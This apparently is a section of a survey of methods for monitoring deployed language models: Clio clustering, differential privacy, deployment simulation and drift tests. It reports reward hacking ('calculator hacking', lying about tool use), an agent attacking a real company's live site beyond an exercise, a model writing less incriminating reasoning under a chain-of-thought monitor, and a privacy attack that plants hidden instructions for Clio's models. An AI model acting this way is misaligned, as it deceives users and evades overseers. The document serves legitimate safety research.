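### Three safety uses

For safety work, Anthropic runs Clio without a minimum cluster size or an auditing step, and staff can trace the results to individual accounts. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* describes this as a different version of Clio, open only to a small number of authorised people. The privacy tests therefore don't cover this version, and users have to trust the access controls.

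The safety version has had its clearest successes against coordinated abuse. *Clio* (2024), Anthropic's announcement, reports that in late September 2024 the company found a network of automated accounts producing spam to push pages up search rankings. Each conversation looked acceptable alone, but many accounts were asking for keywords on the same topic, and their requests formed a large cluster. Anthropic investigated the accounts and banned the network. It also found a group of accounts that used one elaborate prompt for sexual role-play, and some that were reselling access to Claude. Several of these operations varied their wording enough to evade a search for matching text, but Clio could still group their requests because it sorts them by meaning.

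Anthropic also runs Clio when it thinks surprises are likely. It did so in October 2024, after releasing a version of Claude that could operate a computer's desktop, and used the results to refine its safeguards. Before the US elections that year, Claude picked out conversations about American politics and Clio clustered them. Most of the election activity that Anthropic removed was ordinary campaign material, which its rules prohibit.

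The third use is finding errors in existing classifiers. Claude rated how concerning each of 500,000 conversations was, and Tamkin and colleagues compared the average rating in each cluster with the share that Anthropic's classifiers had flagged. The two mostly agreed (correlation 0.71). Where they disagreed, the classifiers often flagged harmless things such as CVs, questions about network programming, and combat statistics from the game Dungeons & Dragons. They also missed translations of sexually explicit text and flagged only 31% of a cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes.

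This comparison partly addresses the difficulty of finding what classifiers miss without labelled cases. It doesn't measure the classifiers' recall, because it treats Claude's ratings as the truth. Those ratings tracked human ones well on 200 conversations (a correlation of 0.84), but a disagreement between Claude and a classifier only shows staff where to look.

### Asking about the model instead of the user

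All three uses concern misuse or the classifiers that detect it. Finding faults in the model requires asking a different question about the conversations. Analysts using Clio don't have to list the possible answers in advance, but they do have to choose the question. If they ask what the user wants, Clio puts a reply that flatters someone about a bad business plan in the same cluster as sound replies about business plans. Flattery could then be common across hundreds of topics without ever forming its own cluster.

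*Values in the Wild* (Huang et al., 2025) is an Anthropic study of the values Claude expresses in conversation. From about 700,000 conversations in one week of February 2025, the researchers kept the roughly 308,000 that called for some subjective judgement and had Claude extract the values expressed in its own replies. They found 3,307 values, with practical ones such as professionalism and clarity among the most common. A few rare clusters, including "dominance" and "amorality", went against Claude's training. The researchers thought that users had probably tricked the model in those conversations. If so, the clusters could help developers find tricks that other safeguards had missed.

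*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma et al., 2026) examined 1.5 million Claude conversations for replies that might weaken a user's autonomy by distorting their view of reality, replacing their own value judgements or leading them to act against their values. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one conversation in 1,000, but were more common in conversations about relationships and other personal matters. Users tended to rate the more worrying conversations higher than others, so a developer who relied on ratings could easily miss this fault or reinforce it through training.

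OpenAI used a different method in *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji and colleagues, 2025), which classified messages from more than a million conversations. The share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to over 70% in about a year. According to *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026), a tool removes personal details, five classifiers assign labels from fixed lists of up to 333, and OpenAI publishes only results that combine at least 100 users. Fixed labels make it easier to compare one month with the next, but they bring back the earlier limitation that a behaviour with no label can't appear in the results.

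In a 2026 pilot, outside researchers used Clio to investigate their own questions (Anthropic, 2026). Groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each studied about 250,000 conversations. The Stanford group found that over half of the conversations involved people delegating work that affects others or is hard to undo. The Oxford group found that refusals and disagreement from Claude were correlated with users pushing back, but this doesn't show which caused which.

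Questions about behaviour are easy to word badly. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that if a question asks Claude to name a problem in every conversation, it will name one even where nothing went wrong. Cluster descriptions can then exaggerate the problem, partly because the prompt that produces them tells Claude to prefer clusters that clearly describe harm. Ordinary legal guidance may be described as "uncredentialed legal advice", for example. Anthropic removed one whole question from Oxford's results because its wording had probably produced misleading clusters.

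Privacy makes such mistakes harder to catch, because the researchers can't read the conversations behind a strange result. The pilot groups first tested their questions on WildChat, where they could check the results, but some questions that worked there failed on Claude's traffic. Anthropic also points out that the 2024 accuracy figures cover only topics. They don't show that Claude can judge its own behaviour, so a study of values or autonomy needs separate validation.

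### Why rare events disappear

Minimum cluster sizes protect individuals by removing whatever only a few people do, but this also removes rare faults. Suppose a fault occurs in one conversation in 100,000, and a developer analyses a million conversations with a minimum cluster size of 50. The sample would contain about ten cases, and the system would discard them even if they formed a perfect cluster. The developer would need about five million conversations to expect 50 cases, and all 50 would have to land in the same cluster.

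Dropping the minimum, as Anthropic does for safety work, is of limited help because the ten cases will probably not form their own cluster. Suppose they are grouped with 990 ordinary conversations on the same subject. The model that describes the cluster reads 50 random summaries, so the chance that it reads any of the ten is about 40% (1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40). One odd summary among 50 is unlikely to change the cluster's name.

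Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse and can't prove that a behaviour is absent. It is suited to finding common faults that nobody has thought to test for, and coordinated misuse, in which the abuser produces many conversations.

### Differential privacy

Some researchers have built systems that do offer a formal guarantee. Differential privacy requires that an analysis give nearly the same results whether or not any one record is in the data:

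Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

M is the analysis, x and x′ are two datasets that differ by a single conversation, and E is any set of possible results. ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection, and δ is a small allowance for failure. With ε = 0.04 and δ = 0, adding someone's conversation can make a given result at most about 4% more likely. With ε = 5, it could make that result up to 148 times as likely, so the formal guarantee is weak, even if the real leakage is small.

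To satisfy this rule, a system adds random noise to its counts. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) built a version of Clio at Google that does this, described in *Urania*. Urania adds noise when placing the cluster centres and when counting the conversations in each cluster. A model then picks up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a set list of about 200, and Urania adds noise to the keyword counts. The model that writes the descriptions receives only the top keywords.

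Liu and colleagues compared Urania's results with those of a simplified Clio on a public set of chatbot conversations. Topic coverage in the table is the share of the simplified Clio's topics that Urania also captured. The last column shows how often a language model chose Urania's summary of a conversation over the simplified Clio's.

| Setting | ε for clustering | ε for keywords | Topic coverage | Urania's summary preferred |
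|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | – | – | 0.907 | – |
| Very low privacy | 10 | 5 | 0.723 | 62% |
| Low privacy | 8 | 4 | 0.461 | 65% |
| Medium privacy | 4 | 2 | 0.271 | 69% |
| High privacy | 2 | 1 | 0.078 | 64% |

The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the loosest setting to 300 at the strictest. The last column shows no apparent loss from privacy because the grader compared two summaries of one conversation and couldn't see that hundreds of topics had disappeared. Both kinds of summary were also poor, averaging below 1.4 out of 5.

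In one of the paper's examples, Urania does worse than the averages suggest. A user asks whether the assistant speaks Russian. The simplified Clio files this under Russian language support, but Urania files it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". Liu and colleagues explain that a word like "Russian" may be missing from the keyword list. An unexpected fault is likely to be misfiled for the same reason, since words normally get onto the list by being common.

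Larger samples give more accurate results because the noise does not grow with the data, so an amount that can obscure a count of ten barely affects a count of ten thousand. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (2026), Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues applied Urania to 2.1 million real conversations in which people made or edited images with Google's Gemini. They kept the total ε for all their published statistics at or below 0.04 and still got roughly 800 clusters, after dropping those with fewer than 50 conversations. No researcher looked at a user's image or prompt.

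That study examined how people use the product, and it shows that strong formal privacy can work for describing common uses. One of its measures is also relevant to finding faults in the model. In conversations about social and viral images, users were about twice as likely to start again with nearly the same prompt as to ask for a small change. Frequent restarts might mean that the model often misses what people want, but users might also be playing.

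A newer method, *SHIP* (2026), addresses a different weakness. Earlier privacy-preserving systems mostly publish each attribute separately, for example one count by topic and another by language, so a fault that appears only for one topic in one language would not show up in either count.

### The privacy attack on Clio and Anthropic's reply

The most serious privacy objection to Clio comes from Annamalai and colleagues, who attacked a copy of it on their own machines. They mixed invented medical chats with 1,000 real ones from WildChat. They assumed an attacker who knows a person's age, gender and one symptom, and wants to learn that person's disease.

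The attacker writes a chat containing the known details, so that Clio places it near the target's chat. The chat also contains hidden instructions for Clio's models to keep the text intact and name the disease in the cluster description. If the minimum cluster size is 50, the attacker submits 49 copies. Clio then keeps the cluster only if the target's chat joins it, so the rule meant to protect the target lets the attacker confirm that the target's chat is there.

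When the copy of Clio ran on open Qwen models, the attacker could confidently extract a disease from 65% of the chats, and nearly every answer was correct. With Claude models, the attacker could do this for 17% of the chats, and every answer was correct. In a larger test with 100,000 chats, where the attacker knew five symptoms, the figure for Claude models fell to 2%. Across all the model families, the auditing model flagged none of the 163 clusters that had leaked a disease and gave more than half of them a perfect privacy score.

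Anthropic replies that the attack is possible but impractical. It publishes the dates of a sample only after the study, so an attacker would not know when to plant chats or what question Clio would be used to answer. The planted chats would have to be selected in a random sample from a very large volume of traffic, and staff read every cluster description before release. Anthropic also gave its pilot data to a privacy lab at Imperial College London, which had two weeks to identify users and failed, though it linked one cluster to a popular open-source project.

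Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit excluded the kind of attacker they have in mind. Outside researchers now help to design the studies, and they or their acquaintances could know enough to plant chats at the right time. Abusers already send Claude huge numbers of conversations, so the number of chats needed may not be an obstacle.

Anthropic has the stronger argument about whether the attack is practical. An attacker can plant a million chats but can't make Clio sample the victim's, a point neither side stresses. If a study samples one conversation in 1,000, any given chat has a 99.9% chance of being left out. But the attack is convincing evidence against the auditing layer, which missed all 163 leaks and should not count as protection against this kind of attack.

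Formal privacy methods protected users better in the same tests, though not perfectly. When Annamalai and colleagues attacked Urania running on Claude models, 48% of the attacker's confident answers were correct at ε = 25 and 65% at ε = 50, compared with 100% for Clio. Both settings give much weaker privacy than the one Google used for its image study. Urania's guarantee applies to each conversation separately, so someone who has discussed the same illness fifty times gets less protection than ε implies.

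Other objections concern the data itself. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that a company could misuse such a system for surveillance and that users may find it invasive. They point to access controls, limits on how long Anthropic keeps data, and their decision to publish how Clio works. The civil society experts they consulted also raised concerns about government access to the data. Adding noise to the published results can't prevent such access, because the developer still holds the original conversations.

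### From a cluster to a correction

In the correction cycle, aggregate analysis is most useful for detection. It can also help diagnose a problem by showing where it is concentrated, for instance in one language or one kind of task. To learn more, someone usually has to read transcripts. Anthropic allows a few authorised staff to do so in safety investigations, but an outside researcher who finds a strange cluster of conversations has to pass it to them.

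Anthropic advises against using open-ended clusters to estimate how often a harm occurs. Two runs on the same data produce different clusters, and each conversation goes into only one cluster, although about 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics. Anthropic recommends counting with fixed categories and using the clusters to see what each category contains. Developers usually measure a fault's rate by having a language model grade individual responses.

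The same instability makes clusters unsuitable for checking whether a fix worked, because a cluster can shrink even when the model has not changed. To track value drift, a developer could ask the same question about a new sample of conversations each month, but it would also have to keep using the same model to answer it. Anthropic plans to keep moving Clio to its latest models. This should improve privacy, but a change in the model that analyses the conversations could be mistaken for a change in the model being studied.

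METR's part of the pilot comes closest to a before-and-after test, because it drew conversations from before and after a Claude release and could compare them using the same questions. Its early results suggest that newer models save users more time. A developer could use the same design to check whether a fault became rarer after an update, provided that the fault was common enough to measure and users had not changed what they asked for.

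## Measuring how often a deployed model misbehaves

Once a developer has found a fault, they need to know how common it is. Flags and complaints can't show this, but the developer can estimate it by running a grader over a random sample of production traffic (the model's real conversations and agent sessions). A grader is a language model instructed to judge whether a response shows a given fault. The estimate is the share of sampled responses that the grader flags.

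Suppose the grader flags 35 responses in a sample of 100,000. For rare events, the standard error of a count is roughly its square root, here about 6, so the 95% range runs from about 23 to 47 per 100,000. A sample seven times as large with the same rate would narrow the range to between 31 and 39.

That range covers only the luck of the draw, and the grader makes mistakes too. If P is the true prevalence, R the grader's recall and F its false-positive rate, the developer should expect to measure

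measured rate = P × R + (1 − P) × F

If a fault occurs 10 times per 100,000 responses, and a grader finds 90% of true cases but wrongly flags one in 10,000 harmless responses, the measured rate would be about 19 per 100,000. More than half of the flagged cases would be false. A larger sample would make the estimate more precise but would not remove this error, so staff have to check some of the flags by hand, as they do with a classifier's flags.

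### The rule of three

Often the grader finds nothing at all. If a fault has prevalence p, the chance that N responses contain no case is (1 − p)^N. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives

p ≈ −ln(0.05) / N ≈ 3 / N

If a developer finds no cases in N samples, it can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/N, a result known as the rule of three. For 100,000 samples the limit is 0.003%, as Sheahan and Carroll (2026) report in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*

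A limit of 0.003% is less reassuring for a large service. A fault that occurs once in a million responses has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of 100,000, but it occurs about 1,000 times in a billion responses. To have a 95% chance of catching even one case, the developer would have to grade about three million responses.

The rule also assumes that the grader catches every case. If the grader's recall is R, the limit becomes 3/(N × R), so missing half the cases doubles the limit.

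Checking whether a repair worked takes many responses for the same reason. If a fault occurred 35 times per 100,000 responses before the repair, 10,000 responses without the fault afterwards would show only that the new rate is below about 30 per 100,000, a limit only slightly below the old rate. To show a tenfold drop, the developer would need about 86,000 responses without the fault.

### Deployment simulation in five steps

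Sampling live traffic reveals a fault only after users have encountered it. Deployment simulation replays past user conversations using an unreleased model to forecast how often that model will misbehave. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) describes how OpenAI does this.

1. The researchers draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
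2. The new model writes the next response, in an environment as close as possible to the live product. The researchers simulate one response per conversation, because simulating several turns did not noticeably improve their early estimates.
3. An automated audit searches the responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. The researchers add any important new kinds to their list, fix the grader's instructions for each kind and count the cases. These rates are the forecast.
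5. After release, they run the same graders on the new model's real traffic. They check whether the list missed anything important, whether each rate moved in the predicted direction and how close the forecast came.

Most safety tests lack the last step, comparing the forecast with the rate measured after release, which lets a developer find out if the forecast was wrong. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) predicted at release that 99.9534% of the model's outputs would comply with the harassment policy, or about 47 violations per 100,000 outputs. The study later measured 63 per 100,000.

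Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, after removing personal details. About 700,000 came from GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They excluded several kinds of conversation, such as those from business accounts. GPT-5 Thinking graded the responses for 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven were disallowed content, such as help with violent crime. Most of the other nine were forms of deception, such as inventing a tool's result or claiming to be working in the background. For those, the grader also read the model's chain of thought.

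Another advantage of replaying conversations is that models are less likely to recognise the simulation as a test, as they often do with ordinary tests. A detector built on GPT-5.2 classed 5.4% of real traffic and 5.1% of simulated traffic as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of the records from every conventional test. A model that behaves well only when tested would therefore find few clues that a simulation was a test.

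### How accurate the forecasts were

The simplest forecast is whether a fault will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared their simulation method with OpenAI's "challenging prompts", a test set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Among disallowed-content categories whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the challenging prompts.

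Those percentages represent 12 and 7 out of 13 changes across three releases. Three of the challenging prompts' six errors concerned extremism, where neither the old nor the new model failed on any prompt. The prompts therefore indicated no direction of change, which the researchers counted as wrong. The simulation still leads, but by a smaller margin, if these three cases are excluded (9 out of 10 against 7) or if the small changes are also counted (20 out of 27 against 16).

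It can be expected to do better because hard prompts measure how a model handles the cases that were hardest for earlier models, which may have little to do with its behaviour in ordinary use. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, for example, failures in the category of violent wrongdoing rose slightly on the hard prompts, while the rate in real traffic fell from about 25 to 16 per 100,000.

Williams and colleagues also preregistered three hypotheses about GPT-5.4, meaning that they wrote them down in public before looking at the results.

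- They expected the simulation to forecast rates better than simply assuming that GPT-5.2's rates would continue. This failed (p = 0.66).
- They expected it to forecast better than estimates derived from the challenging prompts. The final figures favour it (p = 0.047), but the researchers corrected an error after seeing the results, so they don't count this as confirmation.
- They expected to find no new kind of misaligned behaviour in at least 0.003% of GPT-5.4's real traffic. Their audit found none.

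The failure needs some explanation, because the simulation came closer in 11 of the 20 categories. The researchers scored each forecast by how likely it made the observed count. For K cases in N responses and a forecast p, the penalty is

−[K × log p + (N − K) × log(1 − p)]

A large error on a common fault counts far more under this rule than an error on a rare one. The simulation forecast 198 cases of lying about tools per 100,000, very close to the real rate of 207, while GPT-5.2's rate had been 65. But it forecast 127 fabricated facts per 100,000 when the real rate was 322, and GPT-5.2's rate of 268 was a much better guess.

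The researchers note that many rates hardly changed, which favours the naive forecast. Among the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was closer than the naive forecast in eight. This is encouraging, but a developer finds out which categories changed that much only after release.

The timing weakens the results a little further. OpenAI filed its first forecasts before GPT-5.4 came out, then improved the simulation and filed new ones in April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. The forecasts filed before the release did not significantly beat either alternative.

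The 0.003% threshold in the third hypothesis matches the rule of three for 100,000 samples only by coincidence. Williams and colleagues had about 700,000 conversations and assumed that their audit would catch any new behaviour that occurred at least ten times. A behaviour at the threshold would occur about 20 times on average, and fewer than ten times in only one sample out of 200. They chose that strict margin to allow for up to ten new behaviours at once. The weak point is the assumption about the audit, since a result of "none found" could also mean that the audit missed a behaviour.

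The forecasts are useful but too rough to rely on alone. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 per 100,000 might be forecast as 15 or about 7. The worst errors were about ten times larger. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure anything rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. A fault that occurs once in 200,000 messages has only about a 63% chance of appearing in a sample of that size.

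### Calculator hacking

The method's best evidence and its largest error both come from the same behaviour. GPT-5.1 Thinking, deployed in November 2025, often used its web browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched the web. A user could easily have believed that the model had looked something up.

OpenAI named this behavior "calculator hacking" and classifies it as reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well in training without doing what the score is meant to reward. In the GPT-5.4 card, OpenAI lists it as "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations", which suggests that using the calculator let the model avoid giving citations.

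OpenAI wasn't tracking calculator hacking when it released GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues later simulated that release by giving GPT-5.1 the conversations users had had with GPT-5. The behaviour was new in GPT-5.1, but the old user messages still triggered it, and the automated audit detected it. If OpenAI had run the same audit in the autumn of 2025, it would have known about the fault before any user did.

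The third step succeeded here without anyone having to think of the fault in advance. But this is only one case, and an easy one, because calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 had the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour in the study and the researchers already knew about it when they ran the audit. They call the result limited evidence.

The simulation predicted that the behaviour would fall from 11 cases per 100,000 responses in GPT-5.2 to 1.7 in GPT-5.4. Instead, the rate more than tripled to 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. On a service with 100 million responses a day, OpenAI would have expected 1,700 cases a day and got 35,200. A developer who trusted the forecast would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

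To find the cause, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own real conversations. Because the users' messages were exactly right, any remaining difference from the real rate had to come from the simulated environment. Most of the large errors remained. With a perfect environment, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold. The team suspects that the main cause was the software it used to run the model, which differed from the live product's software. It has since replaced that software.

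OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that a simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol in July contained no calculator hacking. This may mean that the model doesn't do it, but only the rate in real traffic can confirm that, because an earlier version of the same method nearly missed the behaviour in GPT-5.4.

### Why tools are hard to simulate

A tool's answer depends on the state of the world, a deeper difficulty that better software will not remove. Replaying a chatbot's reply to a grammar question requires only the conversation, but replaying an agent that reads a file, runs a program and searches the web requires the file, program and web pages as they were at the time. Before the replay, someone may have edited the file or taken a page down. The model then faces a different situation from the original, and unexpected tool failures often lead models to misbehave.

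OpenAI has another language model simulate the tools' outputs, because an unreleased model with access to the real tools could delete data or leak secrets while being tested for that behavior. The simulator can consult the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool outputs, and online services that it can read but not change.

Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI staff had used Codex, the company's coding agent. They showed a model pairs of sessions, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. Without the extra material, it mistook the simulated session for the real one only 11.6% of the time. With all of the extra material, it did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When OpenAI repeated the test for GPT-5.6 Sol, the figure was 42%, so realism needs to be checked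 again for each model.

The simulation of internal use predicted that severe misbehaviour would be more common with GPT-5.6 Sol than it had been with GPT-5.5. Severe misbehaviour means acts that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. OpenAI then saw an increase of similar size when its staff began using the model. This is better evidence for the method than a simulated session that looks realistic, because it compares a forecast with what happened.

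In September OpenAI simulated GPT-6 Astra on more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, and a monitor raised about 53% fewer severe flags for Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of that drop may be an artefact, because the monitor judges misbehaviour from the chain of thought, and OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than Sol to write anything incriminating there. Astra also did better in tests based on its actions, so the improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

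### Replaying public conversations

Outside researchers can't sample a company's private traffic. Sheahan and Carroll tested whether WildChat, a set of conversations from 2023 and 2024, could substitute for that traffic. They had five OpenAI models write new final responses for about 100,000 WildChat conversations, then compared the rates of misbehaviour with those in real ChatGPT traffic.

Estimates from the old WildChat conversations were, on average, within a factor of about three of the real rates. GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking on WildChat about as often as it had in real use, even though the behaviour did not exist when people wrote those messages. Some estimates were much less accurate, and a range that covers 95% of them extends to a factor of about 11 in either direction. In the main study, which covered three of the models, the average error was 1.75-fold with recent private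 traffic and 2.44-fold with WildChat.

WildChat was least accurate for the faults most closely tied to agents' work, such as lying about tools or claiming unfinished work as done. Errors in those six categories were about 37 times larger than in the rest, because WildChat conversations rarely include the long coding tasks that a model could misreport. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

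Hiding the chain of thought from the grader, as most outside researchers would have to, reduced accuracy less. The average error for misaligned behaviour rose from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold. The error rose much more for concealed uncertainty, because the grader can rarely tell from the response alone that the model had doubts.

WildChat may be more useful for comparing companies' models, because companies cannot see each other's traffic. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four developers and used GPT-5.4 to check the responses for any misaligned behaviour. For the 11 models that Anthropic's auditing tool Petri had also assessed, the two methods agreed on which model behaved better in 53 of 55 pairs. This agreement is surprising because Petri uses invented conversations designed to provoke serious misbehaviour. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that both methods may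 simply be measuring how good a model is in general. GPT-5.4 was also grading other OpenAI models, which may have biased the results.

### Telling drift apart from other changes

OpenAI has not been able to check its forecasts for GPT-5.5 fairly. By the time it published the GPT-5.6 card, it had changed its simulation so much that the new measurements of real traffic were no longer comparable with the old forecasts. The fifth step works only if the graders stay the same until the real traffic is measured, and in this case they had changed.

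Anyone tracking value drift from month to month can mistake new user habits or a new grader for a change in the model. A developer can separate the effects of the users, the grader and the model by changing one and holding the other two fixed.

| What the developer compares | What stays fixed | What a difference points to |
|---|---|---|
| Old and new model versions answering the same prompts | Prompts and grader | The model |
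| One model answering last month's and this month's prompts | Model and grader | The users |
| Old and new graders scoring the same stored responses | Prompts and model | The grader |

Developers can't reliably detect changes in a model's behavior from the raw rate of misbehavior in live traffic alone. Williams and colleagues found that, for the typical category of misbehavior, the rate varied more from week to week within one model's release than from one model to the next. Some of that variation came from users and some from OpenAI's updates to the model's standing instructions. A slow change in style, such as the rise in goblin mentions by OpenAI's models, could easily go unnoticed amid this variation until it grew large.

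Freezing the grader is hard when it is a model on someone else's servers. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) describes an experiment on how strongly an AI evaluator shapes the preferences of an agent that adapts to it. The researchers found a strong effect in eight runs in May 2026 but none in eight runs in June, using the same procedure and the same dated version of GPT-4o as the evaluator. They attribute the difference to an unannounced update to GPT-4o, which is an inference from small samples. Still, a developer who had used this evaluator to track drift would have drawn opposite conclusions a month apart.

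A model can behave differently over time even if its weights are fixed. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports a shift between June and August in a Claude model whose weights, by Anthropic's account, do not change. The model reasoned before answering in 59% of runs in June and in all runs later. Software around the model apparently controlled whether it reasoned. One component of the bias under study halved while a related one stayed the same, so a single summary score could have hidden the change completely. The safest grader is therefore an open model that the developer runs on its own machines, with the same software and settings each time.

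With the prompts and grader fixed, the simplest measure of drift is the share of prompts on which two versions behave differently. *RADE* (2026) writes it as

D = Pr[g_t(x) ≠ g_{t+1}(x)]

Here x is a prompt from a fixed set, and g_t(x) is what version t does with it, such as answer, decline or pass the request to a person. The measure identifies prompts that deserve a closer look, but it does not detect changes in the content of an answer. If both versions answer a medical question and only the newer one gives dangerous advice, D does not change. Because models vary from run to run, D is usually above zero even when a version is compared with itself.

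Comparing each version only with the one before it can also miss gradual change. If every update raises the rate of misbehavior by one percentage point and the test can detect only changes of at least three points, the rate will rise by ten points over ten updates without any comparison detecting it. A developer should therefore also compare each new version with a much older one.

### A drift test with known error rates

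In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (October 2026), Kaplan checks such a test before using it. A disposition here is a stable tendency of a model, such as refusing dangerous requests. The test uses two fixed sets of 30 questions, with each question worded six ways. One set tests whether the model turns down power or resources it doesn't need, and the other tests whether it accepts being stopped or modified. A third set contains 35 plainly harmful requests. The open model Llama 3.3 70B graded all the answers.

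To get models whose drift was already known, Kaplan retrained two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on 6,000 medical questions, varying the share of subtly harmful answers. The study compared each retrained model with the same model retrained only on correct answers, because retraining on harmless material can also change a model's behaviour.

To measure false alarms, Kaplan had 40 versions and set-ups of the models answer every question twice. The model was the same both times, so any apparent drift had to be noise. At the 5% significance level, about two of 40 comparisons should produce a false alarm. There were two for self-interest, one for accepting oversight and none for harmful requests.

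To show how much drift the test could miss, the paper reports the smallest change that the test would detect 80% of the time. This equals 2.8 standard errors, the sum of 1.96 for the 5% false-alarm level and 0.84 for the 80% detection rate. For self-interest, it was about 3 points when Qwen reasoned before answering and about 6.5 to 11 points in the noisier set-ups. For the harmful requests, it was 11 to 23 points, so the test would reliably detect only a drastic change. The models' randomness caused most of the noise and the grader at most 16% of it, so adding questions would help more than improving the grader. Halving the detectable change takes four times as many questions.

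The test found the drift that Kaplan had created, but only under some settings. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of acceptable answers on self-interest.

| Share of harmful training answers | Qwen with reasoning on | Qwen with reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

A model trained on 75% harmful answers looked unchanged when tested with reasoning on, but its results shifted by 30 points with reasoning off. At that share of harmful answers, as few as 256 tokens of reasoning hid most of the drift. A developer who tests only the default setting, with reasoning on, could approve such a model and later expose the drift by shortening its reasoning to save money.

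Kaplan also argues that a grader needn't be smarter than the model, because its blind spots cancel out when it scores both versions. That is only partly right. By the formula for the measured rate, the difference between two versions is

change in measured rate = (P₂ − P₁) × (R − F)

When two versions of a model are compared, a constant false-positive rate no longer adds a false baseline, but imperfect recall still makes the measured change smaller than the real one. Kaplan's grader for medical advice recognised 77% of known harmful answers, so with no false positives it would report a 10-point drift as 7.7 points. The formula also assumes that the grader is equally good on both versions. If the newer model misbehaves in subtler ways, recall falls and the developer can miss the drift.

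The experiment covers two small models that Kaplan changed on purpose, not a company's routine updates. Its precision is also of a different order from what rare faults require. A drift of three percentage points is 3,000 cases per 100,000, and calculator hacking tripled without reaching 40. For rare faults, the number of responses needed from each version is roughly

n ≈ 7.84 × (P₁ + P₂) / (P₂ − P₁)²

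where 7.84 is the square of 2.8. To detect a rise from 10 to 20 per 100,000, a developer would have to grade about 235,000 responses from each version. Someone who checks 20 categories every month at the 5% level should also expect about one false alarm a month, and would need to confirm each alarm on a fresh sample before acting on it.

Drift is harder to detect when a model hides it on purpose, and Kaplan did not test such a model. Fixed questions are especially likely to miss hidden drift because they tend to look like tests. Two AI judges rated Kaplan's questions 6 out of 7 for how test-like they seemed. The paper suggests drawing questions unpredictably from real use, as deployment simulation does. The developer would then have to replay the same fresh conversations with both the old and the new version. Otherwise, a change in the users would again look like a change in the model.

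## Reviewing what AI agents do and write

Replaying one response at a time works for a chatbot, but an agent may take hundreds of steps before its final message, and any of them can contain a fault. In a 2026 test that Anthropic later analysed, its model Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a practice target for about 1,800 actions, as instructed. It then turned to the live website of a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one in the exercise, so a reviewer who checked only the earlier actions would have missed the problem.

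### The whole session as evidence

The transcript of an agent session contains the agent's actions, the results its tools returned and its chain of thought. Reviewers need all three because an action can be ambiguous by itself. For example, a command that deletes a user's record looks the same in a practice database and in a company's live one. An earlier tool result may show which database it was, and the chain of thought may show whether the model had noticed.

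An agent's chain of thought is often the most useful part to review. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) had GPT-4o read o3-mini's reasoning on programming tasks and look for reward hacking. This could be far more effective than reading the actions and outputs alone. GPT-4o is weaker than o3-mini, so a monitor doesn't have to be as capable as the model it watches.

Usage classifiers mostly look for harm the user is seeking, whereas a model that reviews sessions checks whether the agent did something its user or developer would object to, such as working around a restriction. The model rates how serious each case is, and because staff have limited time, they read the cases with the highest ratings. A serious case with a low rating will probably never reach a person.

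Developers can review an agent's work during the session or afterwards. A live check examines each action before it takes effect and can block it, but it must be quick and can use only what has happened so far. A later review can use the whole session, including any evidence that an early step was a mistake, but it comes too late to block the action.

### OpenAI's review of its own coding agents

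In March 2026, OpenAI described how it reviews the coding agents its staff use. The monitor, GPT-5.4 Thinking, receives everything the agent saw and did, including the agent's chain of thought. It covers more than 99.9% of internal coding traffic, and most of the remainder comes from custom or local set-ups. People review the more serious cases within 30 minutes.

SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that the system had by then run for five months and reviewed tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 sessions triggered moderate-severity alerts, many because staff were testing the monitor. None triggered the highest-severity alert, which OpenAI reserves for rare and grave misalignment such as coherent scheming.

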